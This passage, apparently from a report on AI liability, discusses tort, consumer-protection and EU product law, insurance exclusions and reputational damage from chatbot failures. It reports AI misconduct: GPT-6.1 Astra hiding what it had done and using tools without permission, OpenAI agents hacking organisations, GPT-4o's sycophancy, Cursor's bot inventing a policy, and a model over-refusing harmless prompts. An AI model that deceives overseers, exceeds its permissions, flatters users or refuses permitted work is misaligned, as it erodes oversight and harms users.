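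The family would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, so the dispute is often over how broadly to describe the harm. The chain would say that it couldn't have foreseen a toddler chewing a grandparent's used patch, while the family would say that any pharmacy can foresee a child swallowing someone else's medicine. The family's description is probably better, because pharmacists already warn about that danger. The chain faced the same difficulty when it sorted questions into kinds to estimate its missing mass, and here too a broader kind makes the event less rare.

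### Design defects and safer alternatives

The family could also claim that the assistant is a defective product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), the American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law, treats a design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers usually compare the harm the alternative would have prevented with its disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness.

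Some states are more favourable to claimants. In California, a claimant can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The family could argue, without proposing better demonstrations, that the chain should have sent every question about a child and a medicine to a pharmacist, or had the assistant give an emergency number whenever a child might have swallowed something. Either safeguard would cover the chewed patch even if no one had foreseen it. The chain could answer that broad safeguards make an assistant less useful, and cite the Qwen model that refused most harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts after its safety training. In response, the family could cite ThinkSafe, which made the same model safer with few false refusals.

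American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answer can be a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that product liability doesn't cover the ideas and expression in a book. The pharmacy chain would argue that its assistant's advice is also ideas and expression, while the family would argue that they are suing over how the software works.

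The best-known ruling on this point came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the company made its characters seem human and didn't protect children. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective.

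In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. They didn't publish the terms. A settlement sets no precedent and doesn't show that either company was at fault, so the central question remains open. It would be especially hard to answer in the pharmacy chain's case, because the family would call a gap in demonstrations a software defect, but the gap appears only in the assistant's words.

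The private suits against OpenAI have not yet settled the question of liability. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped him over several months. They blame features designed to keep users engaged, and say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

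OpenAI counts the good replies to argue that harmful ones are rare, but that is a fairly weak argument in a product liability case. A car whose brakes work on 100 journeys can still have defective brakes. The good replies matter more to causation, because OpenAI can use them to argue that its product didn't cause the death.

### When a developer knows that its training has gaps

Every developer now knows that no set of demonstrations covers everything, and claimants can use this knowledge to prove that a harmful answer was foreseeable. If the pharmacy chain had estimated that 12% of new questions were of unseen kinds, it could hardly claim to be surprised by a bad answer to an unusual question. If it had also forecast that the riskiest question next year would get a bad reply half the time, and released the assistant anyway, a jury might consider that reckless. In many states, juries can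 award punitive damages on top of compensation when a company consciously disregarded a serious danger.

On the day the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. A claimant who was harmed after a long conversation can quote this to show that OpenAI knew about the risk, at least from that date. It isn't evidence that missing demonstrations in particular were the cause, because OpenAI didn't say which part of training was responsible.

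The same knowledge can help a developer. If every possible assistant sometimes fails, a failure alone doesn't show that the developer was careless, so the claimant has to identify something a careful developer would have done differently. A Georgia court accepted much of this reasoning in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation ruling from May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised the claim was false and never published it. Walters argued that a prudent company wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge said that this standard would amount to strict liability, and that Walters hadn't shown which precautions a reasonable company would have taken.

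The court also relied on OpenAI's warnings about mistakes and its efforts to reduce them. It had other grounds for ruling against Walters, including that nobody had believed the statement. A family with an injured child would have a stronger case, because they could name a precaution, such as a test on questions about poisoned children, and because the parent did believe the answer.

A warning may not protect the chain much either. Telling customers that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a frightened parent judge whether this answer is wrong. A specific instruction to call emergency services whenever a child may have swallowed medicine would be more useful and easier to defend. But the chain could also build that instruction into the assistant, and the family's lawyer would surely ask why it hadn't.

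General knowledge of gaps probably helps developers who look for specific dangers and fix them, and hurts those who don't. But a company that expects to do little about what it finds still has a bad incentive to avoid testing, because its test records could become evidence against it.

### Consumer protection: promises about safety

A state can sue over what a company told the public about its product, without waiting for an injured customer. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of endangering children and misleading consumers about safety. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users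 would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Florida had already sued the company in June, and British Columbia in September. Meta has lost $942 million to a similar legal strategy, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

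The details vary by state, but a practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The state usually doesn't have to prove that any particular person relied on the claim. Many states also prohibit unfair practices. Under a common test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

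Rarity therefore matters mainly in relation to what the company promised. If the pharmacy chain advertises its assistant as "safe for your family", one dangerous answer in 100,000 could make that claim misleading, because parents would want to know about it. If the chain instead publishes its test results and says there could be up to 500 failures a year, it is much harder to accuse of deception. In a negligence case, the same statement would be evidence that the failures were foreseeable. The chain should publish it anyway, since a company that hides a known risk is likely to do badly in both deception and negligence cases.

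The states' central allegation is about the chatbot's design. Training that rewards what users like may well make a chatbot agreeable, as much as demonstrations do. If the states prove that OpenAI chose this behaviour to increase use, it will matter little that the worst answers were rare.

### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, settling for the EU a question that is one of the main uncertainties in American law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

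Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. A worried parent is a foreseeable user of a pharmacy helpline, and people are entitled to expect a high standard of medical advice from a pharmacy. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

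A failure rate isn't part of the test, but it can still matter. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that if a model of pacemaker or defibrillator had an abnormally high risk of failure, a court could treat every device of that model as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. The pharmacy chain would therefore want to show that its assistant gives dangerous advice less often than pharmacists do on the telephone. This would be a reasonable argument, though a court might still decide that parents are entitled to expect the right answer about a swallowed opioid every time.

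Claimants often can't see inside a company's software, so the directive helps them get evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose what it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. For the chain, this could include its demonstrations, its test results and its estimate of the missing mass. Such orders may eventually produce the evidence about training that current cases lack. The directive also lets a court presume part of the claim:

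| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

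The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The last one may matter most for language models, because even their developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

The chain couldn't avoid liability on the ground that another company built the underlying model, because whoever sells a product under its own name counts as its manufacturer. If a defect in the base model made the assistant defective, the model's developer can be liable too, and the family can claim the full amount from either company. The chain can't use its terms and conditions to exclude liability. It also can't argue that a defect arose after release if the defect came from an update under the chain's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

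A company has a defence against liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A single well-chosen question would have revealed this failure, so it was discoverable, even though the chain could argue that nobody can test every question and that no method can reliably estimate a very small missing mass.

In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an exploding mineral-water bottle had injured a child. It held that the producer couldn't use this defence under the old rules, because producers knew that bottles sometimes had dangerous flaws, even if they couldn't find the flaw in a particular bottle. Developers are in a similar position, since they know that some inputs produce bad answers but not which ones. The comparison isn't exact, because a gap in training affects every copy of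 a model, whereas the flaw affected a single bottle. Member states can remove the defence for certain products, so developers may be able to use it in some countries but not others.

The directive allows only natural persons to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It would not cover Moffatt's overpriced ticket or the harm to the Munich publisher's reputation. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

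Liability is also limited because information isn't a product, according to the directive's preamble. An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy chain could argue that its assistant's advice is also only information. Its opponents would reply that the assistant's purpose is to produce advice, while a newspaper only carries advice that somebody wrote. Their argument seems stronger, especially because the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot's answer.

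### Proposals for new liability rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover cases that product liability doesn't reach. It would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes concern among members of the European Parliament that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong. For example, a company whose database an AI agent broke into during Anthropic's security tests can't claim under the product directive, because it isn't a natural person.

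Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued over a replacement on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covers testing and development, and pointed out that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which don't yet apply. But the AI Act mainly sets out what companies must do, and the Munich court noted that it gives people a right to complain to a regulator rather than a claim of their own. It therefore doesn't determine who pays an injured person.

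American senators have concentrated on AI agents that break into computer systems. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a plan by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, then introduced a bill with civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A company would therefore seldom be found reckless for a rare failure that nobody anticipated, though it might be if it had forecast the failure and ignored it.

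At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also warned that criminal laws on hacking can be hard to apply, because they often require proof of intent and lawmakers wrote them with human offenders in mind. Ohm thought civil courts could already hold companies accountable under existing consumer protection and tort law.

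Strict liability is particularly useful for rare failures because a company that must pay whether or not it knew about a danger has less reason to avoid looking for it. The company also pays for failures that would have cost too much to prevent, so the injured person doesn't bear the loss. The drawback is that a company may withdraw a helpful service, or make its assistant refuse every question about medicines, even if the assistant does much more good than harm. How often that happens will depend partly on whether insurers will cover the risk.

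## Reputational and commercial damage

Even if the parent never sues, they may post a screenshot of the assistant's reply. Thousands of people could then see the chain's worst answer of the year, and few of them will ask how many good answers the assistant gave.

### From a failure rate to a news story

Suppose the assistant handles 50 million conversations a year and gives a dangerous answer in one out of 100,000, or 500 in total. If one in 100 of these answers reaches the news, the chain can expect five stories a year. With *n* conversations, a failure rate of *p*, and a share *s* of failures that become news independently of each other, the chance of at least one story is about

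$$1 - e^{-nps}$$

| Conversations a year | Failure rate | Failures | Chance of at least one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 5% |
| 50 million | 1 in 1 million | 50 | 39% |
| 50 million | 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 99% |

Bad publicity depends on the number of failures, so a large company needs a much lower failure rate than a small one to stay out of the news. Making the assistant ten times as reliable would still leave the large chain with a 39% chance of a negative news story, while a chain a hundredth of its size has a 5% chance without any improvement.

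The figure of one in 100 is invented, but the real share is probably higher for a chatbot than for a telephone helpline, because a chatbot's advice is in writing, while bad advice over the phone often leaves no record. Other people can also ask the chatbot the same question to see whether they get the same answer.

A single bad reply also gives readers some reason to worry, because every customer talks to the same model. A pharmacy chain, by contrast, can retrain or dismiss one careless pharmacist. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, all with the same default personality. If one in a million of them had posted a strange reply, there would have been 500 such posts a week.

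Customers also treat a chatbot's answer as the company's own. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) notes that an invented policy looks like a real one when it comes from a company's support channel. The July 2026 article retells the Air Canada case, so an error that cost the airline C$812 was still producing bad publicity more than two years after the ruling.

### An invented rule at Cursor

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding assistant, logged some users out whenever they switched computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, a chatbot called "Sam" replied by email, citing a rule that Cursor did not have. As eWeek reports, it said the logouts were intentional because Cursor works "with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

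The programmer did not know that Sam wasn't human, according to dev.ua. When the reply appeared on Reddit, other users took it as confirmation of a new policy, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor posted a correction three hours later. CX Network reports that by then angry users were calling the rule "asinine".

The logouts came from a software bug that affected people with slow connections. Cursor fixed it, promised refunds to affected users and began labelling support replies written by AI, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*. One of the company's founders apologised. The known damage is some refunds and several public cancellations, which is not much for a company whose product Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, described as soaring in popularity.

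Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, called Sam's reply a hallucination, which describes the error but not what in the bot's training caused it. Schulman argued that demonstrations can teach a model to answer without knowing, and that may have happened with Sam. But base models invent facts too, so we can't say that a gap in demonstrations was responsible.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The cause is known, and it was not a gap in demonstrations. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

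OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on its reinforcement learning. It had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The results of its other behaviour tests were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results and user feedback, which it later called "the wrong call".

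The update changed the tone of ordinary conversations, so this wasn't a rare failure either. It still became a big story, and several journalists who wanted to cover it contacted Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI.

OpenAI lost a release and several days of work in the episode, though it didn't estimate the financial cost. It also made later releases harder to approve. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, but it now promised to let such problems block a launch, even when the measurements looked good, and to consider an extra round of testing with volunteers.

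### A hacking incident that slowed development

A 2026 failure involving AI agents rather than a chatbot had a larger commercial effect. OpenAI's agents attacked organisations including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then announced that it was slowing its AI development. TechSpot reports that the company cited both the attack and the "critical" hacking ability of its new Astra model. OpenAI also halted its largest reinforcement learning run, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company gave no date for resuming.

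For a company that sells AI models, stopping a training run probably delays its products. We can't attribute the whole delay to the attack, because the model's hacking ability might have caused a delay anyway. OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment, but we can't infer from this whether missing demonstrations played any part.

How a company handles an incident can cause further damage. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in September 2026 for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems.

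### Thin evidence from share prices

The pharmacy chain can't use these cases to estimate how much a bad answer usually costs, because they are well known for the attention they attracted. Share prices offer a more systematic measure, but the evidence is thin. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) examined five American companies. It measured cumulative abnormal returns, the summed differences between a share's actual returns and those expected without the incident. The average was −21.04%, equivalent to a loss of about $2.1 billion for a company worth $10 billion.

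One company could account for most of the average loss across the five, since the average would be about the same if four had lost 5% each and the fifth 85%. The study also found a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow at companies with AI incidents, but this may be because struggling companies have more incidents. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days, less than bank shares often move in a single day.

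The 21% figure is no basis for a forecast. Even in the much larger samples used to study cyberattacks, an apparent fall in share prices can lose its statistical significance after corrections for bias. Share-price studies also leave out many incidents. They could not include the Cursor or GPT-4o episodes, for example, because neither Anysphere nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in April 2025.

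Listed companies also describe AI risks in their official filings, but these statements are poor evidence of cost. A company has good reason to mention any risk that might later hurt investors, however unlikely. Investors already bring class actions over allegedly misleading statements about AI capabilities or prospects. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog about insurance, cites *D'Agostino v. Innodata* as an example. If the pharmacy chain wrote in a filing that its assistant "may make mistakes", investors would not learn how often it makes them or what they cost.

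### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Insurance could pay for some of the damage, but many insurers are trying to exclude it. Older policies seldom mentioned AI. Fenwick, a law firm, says a cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology company's professional policy might pay for harm from faulty software. Insurers now want to define what they cover. Some explicitly cover AI, but exclusions are more common.

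The most influential exclusions come from the analytics company Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for the industry. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any model that learns from data and can create content or responses.

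With this exclusion, the pharmacy chain's general liability policy would cover neither the toddler's brain damage nor a false accusation by the assistant that a local doctor overprescribed. Buying the assistant from another company probably wouldn't help. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the definitions in insurers' filings don't distinguish a company's own AI tools from a supplier's. Some insurers apply their exclusion to the whole liability policy, and others only to personal and advertising injury.

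In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, described "a major shift" in how insurers treat AI. She has seen more of them apply to state regulators to use new AI exclusion forms. The insurer Berkley has gone further and introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion in policies that protect directors and professionals.

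The law firm Jones Day (2026) argues that a cyber or property policy may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business, for example by disrupting its supply chain. The pharmacy chain might therefore recover some of its losses if the assistant ruined a week of stock orders, but nothing for the child's injury.

A blanket exclusion also applies however carefully a company tests its assistant, whether it fails once in 1,000 conversations or once in 10 million. Dedicated cover could cost less for safer assistants. Darryl Smith, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, said in Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the standard exclusions are an important step towards defining and pricing these risks.

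Insurance policies that cover these failures will be hard to price. An insurer, like a developer, struggles to estimate a very small failure rate, and it also has to consider how many of its customers use the same base model. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year. But a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from hundreds of companies in the same week.

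Even generous liability insurance, which pays people who make claims against the chain, wouldn't cover the loss of customers who read about the toddler and take their prescriptions elsewhere.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

A company that can't insure against a failure can still delay the release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day.

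Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive, and reportedly tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also went beyond its instructions, using outside tools and services without asking permission. Both problems make it more dangerous for the model to work without human help, which people had expected it to be especially good at.

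The decision to shelve the model fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode that deception could block a launch. The company gave safety as its reason and didn't mention reputation. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and "when we ship it to users". Another incident so soon after the Hugging Face attack and the Australian apology would have been particularly damaging, but that doesn't show what motivated the decision.

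OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour but not its cause in training, so this also isn't a known case of missing demonstrations. We can't conclude that OpenAI would hold back a model over a failure that happens once in a million conversations, because both problems were common enough to show up in internal tests.

The pharmacy chain could work out whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose its assistant saves $200,000 a month, and repairing a known fault would take two months. Releasing the assistant now and repairing the fault later would save an extra $400,000. But at five news stories a year, those two months would produce an average of 0.83 stories. If each story costs $1 million in lost business, the expected damage is about $830,000, so the chain should wait. It should release now only if a story costs less than $480,000. The chain would have to guess the cost per story, because the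 share-price study is far too weak to supply it.

This calculation counts only failures that become public, which aren't necessarily the most harmful ones. If the assistant swore at a customer, the screenshot would spread within hours. But if it wrongly told a parent to keep an eye on the toddler and ring back if anything changed, the reply would look careful, and the parent might never learn of the mistake. A chain that cared only about its reputation would fix the swearing first, even if the bad advice did more harm.

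Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The pharmacy chain's calculation supports this argument, because it includes the business the chain would lose after a news story but leaves out the child's injury unless somebody reports it.
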